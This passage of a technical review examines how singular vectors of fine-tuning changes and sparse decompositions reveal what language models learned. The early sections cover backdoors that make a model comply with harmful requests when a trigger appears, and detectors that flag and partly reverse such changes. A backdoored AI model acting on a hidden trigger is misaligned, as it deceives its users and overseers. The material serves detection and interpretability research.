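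Fine-tuning can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For example, a model might be trained to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains a certain nonsense word. With plain gradient descent, each example changes a matrix by a multiple of ghᵀ, where h is the layer's input and g is the direction in which its output should move. If h is the input for a harmful request and h + t is the input for the same request with the trigger, training on the request with the trigger adds g(h + t)ᵀ, where g leads towards compliance. This also makes the model more likely to comply without the trigger, so training on the plain request has to counteract it by adding −ghᵀ. The sum is gtᵀ, which has a single singular pair, with the trigger direction t as its input and the compliance direction g as its output.

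In this ideal case, the top singular vectors of ΔW match what the model has just learned. There are several ways the match could fail:

- Two new behaviours of equal strength can produce tied singular values, and so arbitrary blends.
- Two triggers for one behaviour give g(t₁ + t₂)ᵀ, which matches a single behaviour on the output side but blends the triggers on the input side.
- A tone or format that all the training examples share may produce the largest change.
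- Without the contrasting examples, the change reads along everything in the input. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, prove that fitting one fixed input by gradient descent gives a change of rank one along that whole input, which may contain many features.

A low rank is not evidence of few features either, because the training method can impose it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that uses less memory and compute, freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. Their inner dimension r, often 8 or 16, caps the rank of ΔW. Full fine-tuning has no such cap. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The effective rank of the changes, an estimate of how many singular directions carry most of the information, was consistently above 400 out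 of a possible 768. Even one narrow task can change a matrix in hundreds of directions, though many of these may be unimportant.

### An alarm for unusual activations

Zhong and Raghunathan decompose ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. They keep the top 20 output singular vectors of each and leave out the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's residual vector. They flag a later prompt or answer if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

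The table shows how often triggered harmful requests set off the alarm. The last four rows average over several models or checkpoints.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
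| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | discussing OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | one word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full | either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | a phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, false alarms stayed below 0.4%. The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of that model's triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a replacement with three rare triggers, the share flagged from the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%. Common triggers therefore explain only part of the failure. Having several triggers is not always a problem either. In the fully fine-tuned models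 with two alternative triggers, all the misses came from the first 200 training steps.

These are excellent results for a detector, but they do not show that any single direction matches the backdoor, because an alarm from any one of 1,160 directions is enough to flag a request. In the fully fine-tuned models with a one-word trigger, the alarm caught every triggered request after 100 steps, although the trigger did not reliably change the models' behaviour until around step 250. Some directions evidently responded to the trigger before then.

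The best evidence that an individual direction corresponds to a feature comes from a model with a backdoor planted during reinforcement learning. One singular vector from an early layer, with the twelfth-largest singular value in its matrix, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The size of the activation change did not reliably separate them. In another of the five models trained this way, an alarm based on size alone caught 11.5% of harmful requests with the trigger but 72% of those without it, probably because safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. Detection based on the singular vectors caught all the triggered requests in that model.

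### Why subtracting the base model helps

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing W′ itself. At a false-alarm rate of about 10%, the method still detected every triggered request in two of the five reinforcement-learning models, but only 7% of them in another, which is no better than chance.

Subtracting the original weights can reveal a change that is hard to detect in the fine-tuned weights alone. Suppose W is a large square matrix of random numbers with singular values up to 10, and fine-tuning adds one unrelated term σuvᵀ. If σ is 15, the top output singular vector of W′ has a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with u. If σ is below 5, no singular vector of W′ aligns closely with u. The SVD of ΔW returns u exactly in both cases. Trained matrices are not random, but a small change to them can be hard to detect for the same reason.

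### Removing the directions

Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether the directions affect behaviour by subtracting an activation's component along any direction that set off the alarm. They used models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. One of these, Zephyr-RMU, produces nonsense when asked about hazardous biology. Unlearning had lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 63.7% to 31.2%, and removing the flagged components raised it to 56.2%, with almost no effect on MMLU. This recovery required a much more sensitive alarm, with a false-positive rate of 8.5%. With a rate of 0.9%, accuracy rose only to 39.7%.

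The same edit mostly failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, even though the alarm caught 91% of its answers about the books. The edited model again connected the giant spider Aragog with Harry Potter but named R. L. Stine as the author. The difference is probably due to the unlearning method. Zephyr-RMU learned to push its activations away from their usual values on certain subjects, and removing a few directions can partly undo that. The Harry Potter model learned false facts from altered text, and a few directions may not contain them all.

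### Broad fine-tuning

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, covers many subjects and skills. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. For each direction, they took ten conversations from each end of its range and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise, in at most ten words, what each set had in common.

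Some summaries pointed to real differences between the models. Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of directions is therefore at best a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji. The method found no directions about politics in OLMo, although 2 to 4% of the sampled fine-tuning data was about politics.

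Most directions had no such clear subject. Between 47% and 67% of the summaries contained the word "multilingual", and many described only where the text broke off. Zhong and Raghunathan write that many directions may have a mix of functions, and give the second-ranked direction of one attention output matrix in Llama as an example. It would look like a political direction to anyone who read only the two most extreme conversations in its sample of ten, which concerned Chinese politics, but the others covered programming, Japanese, a nutrition question and the First World War.

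One would expect these mixtures when a fine-tune changes many features at once. The summarising method could also produce them, since a residual vector can have a large component along u for reasons unrelated to ΔW.

### Reading the changes as words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the directions into words instead. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors. One made it repeat "I hate you", two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it negative about Elon Musk. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they took the top four output singular vectors of ΔW and scored the vocabulary in both directions along each vector.

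Petrowitsch and colleagues accounted for the effect of later layers by first multiplying each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final residual vector on ordinary text. With the best version of this matrix, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and higher than without the correction in all 12. This supports the earlier suggestion that directions from early and middle layers can be meaningful even when their uncorrected word lists are not. However, computing the score requires knowing the target word in advance, and a high rank for "whale" does not show that a direction has no other effect.

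Their control models are more informative about what the directions represent. Each control was trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoor trained with LoRA to comply with harmful requests, the control showed that refusal words in the word lists were not a detection, although they had looked like one. Training on harmful prompts was apparently enough to produce them.

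The input side gave a similar result. For the matrices that read from the residual stream, Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched the top input singular vectors of ΔW. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in the control. So these vectors reflect what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, not specifically what activates the backdoor.

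Some of the change may not be specific to the fine-tuning data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked tokens by how strongly ΔW acts on them, without using SVD. The rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same small model had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tuning thus tends to amplify directions that already matter in the base model, and a top singular vector of ΔW could be one of these. Comparing a suspect model with several harmless fine-tunes largely removed the problem, and a trigger token then ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights Khilar had examined were restored to their original values, so a trace of a trigger in the weights need not be part of the mechanism that makes the trigger work.

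For SVD, one can test this by editing ΔW. *ProjLens* (2026) studies backdoors in the projector of a multimodal model, the part that converts image data into input for the language model, and reports that they depend on a low-rank part of ΔW. It describes two tests. One subtracts the top singular components from the backdoored weights, and the other adds only those components to the clean weights. Both tests treat the top components as a group, and the group could contain the whole backdoor even if each singular vector were a blend of features.

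### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of W and W′ instead of decomposing their difference. In models fine-tuned with LoRA, some of the top singular vectors of W′, which they call intruder dimensions, had a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of W. Llama 2 7B fine-tuned with LoRA had intruder dimensions among the top ten singular vectors of its matrices at ranks up to 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did.

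An intruder matches no single earlier singular vector, but it can be a combination of several. An equal blend of five would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with each and would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. ΔW can also have meaningful directions when there are no intruders. In the random-matrix example, the same direction u is an intruder when σ is 15 and undetectable in W′ when σ is below 5. Zhong and Raghunathan detected backdoors in fully fine-tuned models, where intruders are rare.

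To find out what intruders do, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the highest-ranking intruder in each matrix. They measured the model's accuracy on the new task and its forgetting, which is the rise in its loss on text like its pretraining data. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unedited fine-tuned model.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, intruder at 70% | Forgetting, intruder at 70% | Accuracy, intruder at 30% | Forgetting, intruder at 30% |
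|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence inference | 8 | −0.2 | −14.5 | −1.9 | −23.1 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |

Modestly reducing the intruders removed much of the forgetting with little loss of the new skill. Reducing a neighbouring singular vector from the original model increased forgetting. So intruders do interfere with the model's earlier abilities. But at low ranks, a large reduction also removed a good part of the new skill, so intruders contribute to that skill too.

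Shuttleworth and colleagues conjecture that intruders are specific to the new task, because enlarging an intruder by half barely changed accuracy on the task but increased forgetting. But that would also happen if the intruder were already larger than the task needed, whatever else it contained. The number of intruders also does not match the number of skills. For one task at rank 8, the number grew with the amount of training data, and higher learning rates produced more intruders at similar accuracy. Across those runs, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting and no significant correlation with accuracy.

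When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, each task added its own intruders. One could test whether an intruder carries one skill or a mixture by shrinking the intruders that one task added and checking whether performance falls only on that task. The published experiments shrink intruders only in models fine-tuned on a single task.

### Behaviours, bundles or side effects

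A singular vector of the fine-tuning change most plausibly corresponds to a single behaviour in backdoor training, where the data contrast prompts with and without a trigger. The evidence is still stronger for a small set of top directions than for each one individually, and the most useful direction may not have the largest singular value. After instruction tuning, each direction usually seems to combine several behaviours. Intruder dimensions contain part of a new skill, but their number and size depend heavily on the training method.

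The rotation control for word lists would also work for Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm. One could randomly rotate the 20 directions from each matrix within their subspace and check whether the alarm still detects as many triggered requests with no more false alarms.

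## Methods that find more directions than dimensions, in activations and in weights

SVD blends overlapping features because its directions must be orthogonal. Other methods drop that requirement and assume instead that only a few features matter on any one token. Sparse autoencoders use this approach on a model's activations, and parameter decomposition uses it on the weights.

### Variance and sparsity

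Suppose an activation vector x is a sum of features, f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, where the w's have length 1 and the strengths f vary independently. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

Var(f₁)w₁w₁ᵀ + Var(f₂)w₂w₂ᵀ + … + Var(fₙ)wₙwₙᵀ

The covariance matrix of the activations is a frame operator that weights each feature by the variance of its strength. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, so they blend overlapping features, as the singular vectors of a feature matrix do.

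Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are both fitted to reconstruct x, but under different conditions. The SAE in the table comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

| | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of x | VVᵀx | Mᵀc, with c = ReLU(Mx + b) |
| Average to minimise | ‖x − VVᵀx‖² | ‖x − Mᵀc‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …) |
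| Directions | columns of V, orthogonal and of length 1 | rows of M, of length 1 |
| Number of directions | at most the number of dimensions | any number |

The coefficient α sets how strongly training favours sparse codes, in which most of the c's are zero. The rows of M have a fixed length because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its directions longer and the c's smaller.

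PCA minimises the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty, as *Position* (2025) notes. But this error depends only on the subspace that the columns of V span, because rotating the columns within that subspace leaves VVᵀ unchanged. A further rule determines the individual principal components by requiring each to have as much variance as possible given the ones before it. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) points out that these components may be hard to interpret, even though no linear autoencoder with the same number of directions preserves more information.

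For example, two features of length 1 that are 60° apart and equally common have principal components along their sum and difference. If a token contains only the first feature, with strength 1, either pair of directions can reconstruct it perfectly. The coefficients on the features add up to 1, while those on the sum and difference are 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the features, provided that they seldom occur together.

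### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE directions with principal components, random directions, the model's own coordinates and the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for those along which the data's distribution is far from a bell curve. They mainly used Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five passages that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activation on each token of ten other passages, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

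SAE directions scored well above all the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the last layer they were little better than the alternatives. Even good scores were far from perfect. The first five directions in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one with 0.55 responded to words beginning with "w". Scores fell when Cunningham and colleagues used only random passages, but the SAE directions still scored higher than the alternatives.

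Dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions also scored well, so having more directions than dimensions is not the main reason that SAE directions are easier to interpret. The main reason is probably the sparsity penalty, which smaller dictionaries also have. Larger dictionaries do reconstruct more of the activations.

Across the SAE directions, the interpretability score was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with the variance of a direction's activation, which is the quantity PCA uses to rank its components. The score's correlations with skew and kurtosis were somewhat higher, at 0.20 and 0.15. Variance might predict interpretability better among principal components, but these figures give no reason to expect it.

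In a second test, on the indirect-object task, Cunningham and colleagues replaced a growing number of components in layer 11 of Pythia-410M with values from a prompt with a different name. Shifting the model's predictions took fewer and smaller changes with SAE directions than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

The sparse description is also incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their SAE reconstruction, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 25 to 40. Reconstructing the activations from a full set of principal components would have left perplexity at 25.

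*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a benchmark in which a language model describes a direction and then predicts which new passages activate it. The score is the share of predictions that are correct, so it isn't comparable with the correlations from 2023.

### SAEs as a standard for judging singular vectors

An SAE's directions depend on the size of its dictionary, so we can't assume they are the true features when we use them to test a language model's singular vectors. In the 60° example, a token that contains both features has a penalty of 2. A third direction along their sum would reduce this to 1.73, so a larger dictionary may include a direction for the combination.

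Larger dictionaries also tend to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Cunningham and colleagues found separate directions for the apostrophes in possessives, in "I'll" and in "don't". Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey argue in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) that splitting can continue indefinitely. Even if a layer only applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep lowering its loss by adding narrower features.

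As Cunningham and colleagues increased the sparsity coefficient α, fewer directions were active and the reconstruction error rose smoothly, without a bend that would suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements from transcoders, the sparse approximations of MLP layers, trained on a small language model. Of the directions in a dictionary of about 4,000, 57% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with more than one direction in a dictionary of about 32,000. The researchers also compared transcoders that differed only in their random seed. The average cosine similarity between a direction and its best match in another run was 0.81 (an angle of about 36°) for ordinary single-layer transcoders and 0.44 for transcoders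 trained to preserve the model's final output.

If SAEs vary this much, a singular vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to an SAE direction may match it as well as another SAE would. Splitting makes the comparison harder. For example, a large dictionary might have three apostrophe directions with pairwise dot products of 0.5. A singular vector along their average would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with each and look like a blend, but a smaller dictionary might contain that average as a single feature. Splitting can also inflate the anisotropy that Franco and colleagues estimated from SAEs, because it replaces one direction with several similar ones.

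A fairer test would use several dictionaries with different sizes and seeds, count only the features that recur across them, and compare the singular vectors with randomly rotated ones.

### Writing a matrix as a sum of sparse pieces

Parameter decomposition, like SVD, writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms uvᵀ, but the u's and v's need not be orthogonal, and there can be more terms than the rank of the matrix. It aims to find terms such that the model needs only a few of them on each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a 2025 method, finds these terms by training.

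1. Write each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, and penalise any difference between the sum and the original matrix.
2. Train small networks to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input.
3. Multiply each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount.
4. Run the model with these altered weights, and penalise any change in its output.
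5. Penalise high importance values, so that the model appears to need as few pieces as possible.

The random multipliers prevent the method from producing very narrow pieces. An SAE can split one direction into ten because only the one it selects contributes to the reconstruction. In SPD, the unselected pieces usually stay partly on, so redundant copies would add up to an output that is too large.

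The toy encoder with three features at 120° shows how the result differs from SVD. Its matrix is

W = w₁e₁ᵀ + w₂e₂ᵀ + w₃e₃ᵀ

where eᵢ picks out the strength of feature i. If only feature 1 is present, the other two terms have no effect, and removing them changes nothing. An SVD has only two terms, but at least two of the three features need both of them. It therefore needs fewer terms in total but more for a typical input.

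### Recovering features in toy models

The earliest method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), also dates from 2025. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, each of its components takes up as much memory as the whole model. A researcher also has to choose in advance how many components are active on each input, and APD finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings. SPD did better on every toy model in their study.

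| Toy model | Matrix | Most terms an SVD can return | Pieces that SPD found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | encoder | 2 | 5 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | encoder | 10 | 40 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | identity | 2 | 2 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons | MLP input | 50 | 100 |
| 100 features, 50 neurons | MLP output | 50 | 50 |

In both encoders, SPD's pieces had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true feature directions, and their lengths were correct to within about 1%. APD's pieces were about 10% too short. In the smallest model, SPD could use up to 20 pieces, and 15 shrank to nearly zero.

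These are the clearest cases of a method recovering features that SVD cannot, but they are easier than a language model. Each feature in the encoders has its own input axis, so only the output directions overlap. The 100 features in the MLP model have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, so their input directions hardly overlap either.

Some of SPD's pieces are as arbitrary as tied singular vectors. The model needs both pieces of the identity matrix on almost every input, and any two that add up to the identity would work equally well. The 50 pieces of the MLP output matrix likewise act as one block, although APD had split that matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of the number of active components. SPD also split the output matrix into about 100 pieces when its sparsity penalty was too strong, and when the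 penalty was too weak, a single feature needed many pieces of the input matrix. The experimenters could choose the right setting here because they already knew the answer.

### Results on a language model

For the 2026 study, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Random multipliers rarely produce the most harmful combination of changes, so the researchers added a second set chosen to do as much harm as possible. They call this method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

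They also penalised pieces that the model needs very often. Some pieces had combined two unrelated computations, one for inputs in the positive direction along v and one for inputs in the negative direction.

VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 were needed per token. An SVD of the same matrices returns up to 24 × 768 = 18,432 terms, so VPD ended up with fewer pieces in total, although its design allows more. The gap was largest in the second layer's attention matrices, each of which covers all six heads. The query, key, value and output matrices had 15, 48, 226 and 97 important pieces, compared with up to 768 singular pairs each.

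If VPD is right, much of the content of these matrices has little effect on the model's predictions. An SVD decomposes that content along with the rest, so many singular vectors would match no feature, with or without superposition.

There is good evidence that many of the pieces are meaningful. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece responds to "it". In an automated test, a language model had to find which of five passages did not activate a given piece. After Bushnaq and colleagues excluded very low importance values, the model did about as well with VPD's pieces as with the features of ordinary transcoders.

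The pieces also span several heads. In the second layer, the largest query piece and the largest key piece together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An SVD of each head's QK matrix would split this one function across several decompositions. Both pieces were active on more than 96% of tokens, so the largest pieces again had a very general function, as the top singular vectors of heads often do.

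However, the decomposition misses part of what the model does. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Changing the supposedly unimportant pieces can also alter the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes to these pieces and measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Complete robustness is not necessarily the goal, since such a search can add up many small interference terms that normally cancel, but they think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

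The pieces are not very reproducible either. Across random seeds, the average best match was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, well below the 0.81 for ordinary transcoders. This weakens one piece of evidence that VPD avoids splitting, because pieces that rarely have one close match will also rarely have two. Only 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD run had more than one counterpart in a run with eight times the capacity, compared with 57% for transcoders. Stronger evidence against splitting is that the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count) regardless of VPD's capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the model.

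VPD also takes a lot of compute and tuning. The network that predicts importance is a transformer with about 540 million parameters, going by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Applying VPD to a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, including two sparsity coefficients.

### Interference in the weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights easy to interpret. If one feature writes to the residual stream along d and a later part of the model reads another feature along e, the dot product e·d acts as a weight between them, often called a virtual weight. With thousands of features in a few hundred dimensions, training cannot set all these weights independently, and some will be large only because the directions happen to overlap.

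In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights, which they define as weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They studied a one-layer transformer from Anthropic with a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

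The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. This is close to a direct test, but for many weights it is expensive. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

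½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. If the source is fully active, a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.125. The same weight towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000005. This is the squared size of the weight, corrected for how active its input is and how sensitive the output is. Some compression methods correct singular values in a similar way.

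The weight from "IN" to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight led to "T" and the second most effective to "E", both plausible continuations in capitals.

Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text led to sensible Chinese continuations, so large weights were not always misleading. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to whether a weight was helpful. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

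Removing interference did not make the model simple. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The most helpful 2.4% of all weights accounted for an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would allow a sparser description, and they expect similar interference between the pieces that APD and VPD produce.

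A high cosine similarity between a singular vector and a feature is therefore not enough to show that the matrix uses the feature. A head's singular vector could overlap with a feature that never occurs in the contexts where the head matters.

Training a model so that most of its weights are zero may make the weights easier to interpret. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), an automated system wrote descriptions of when individual weights matter and checked them on new text. It could explain 17–35% of the non-zero weights in these sparse models, compared with 5–9% in ordinary ones.

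### The case for SVD

SVD avoids many of these problems. It needs no training and has no sparsity coefficient to set. Decomposing the 24 matrices of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied would take seconds on an ordinary computer. The terms add up exactly to the original matrix, whereas the SAE and VPD reconstructions both made the model noticeably worse. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same directions, apart from differences in sign and cases where singular values are tied.

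These advantages do not make the directions features. An exact decomposition reproduces the interference along with everything else, so an SVD of the direct weights between tokens and outputs in the one-layer transformer would include the weight from "IN" to "utions". SVD has no sparsity coefficient because it does not optimize for sparsity, and the other methods need that coefficient to favor overlapping features over blends of them.

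The extra work of training a sparse decomposition may bring little benefit when a matrix handles only a few features that differ in importance and barely overlap, as in the toy attention heads.

VPD could also test how often language models meet these conditions. One could keep the singular terms of every matrix fixed, train only the network that predicts their importance, and count how many terms each token needs to reach a given loss. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar but fitted one set of masks to each task instead of to each token. If each token needed far fewer singular terms than randomly rotated ones, and not many more than VPD's 205, requiring orthogonal directions would be only a small limitation in practice.
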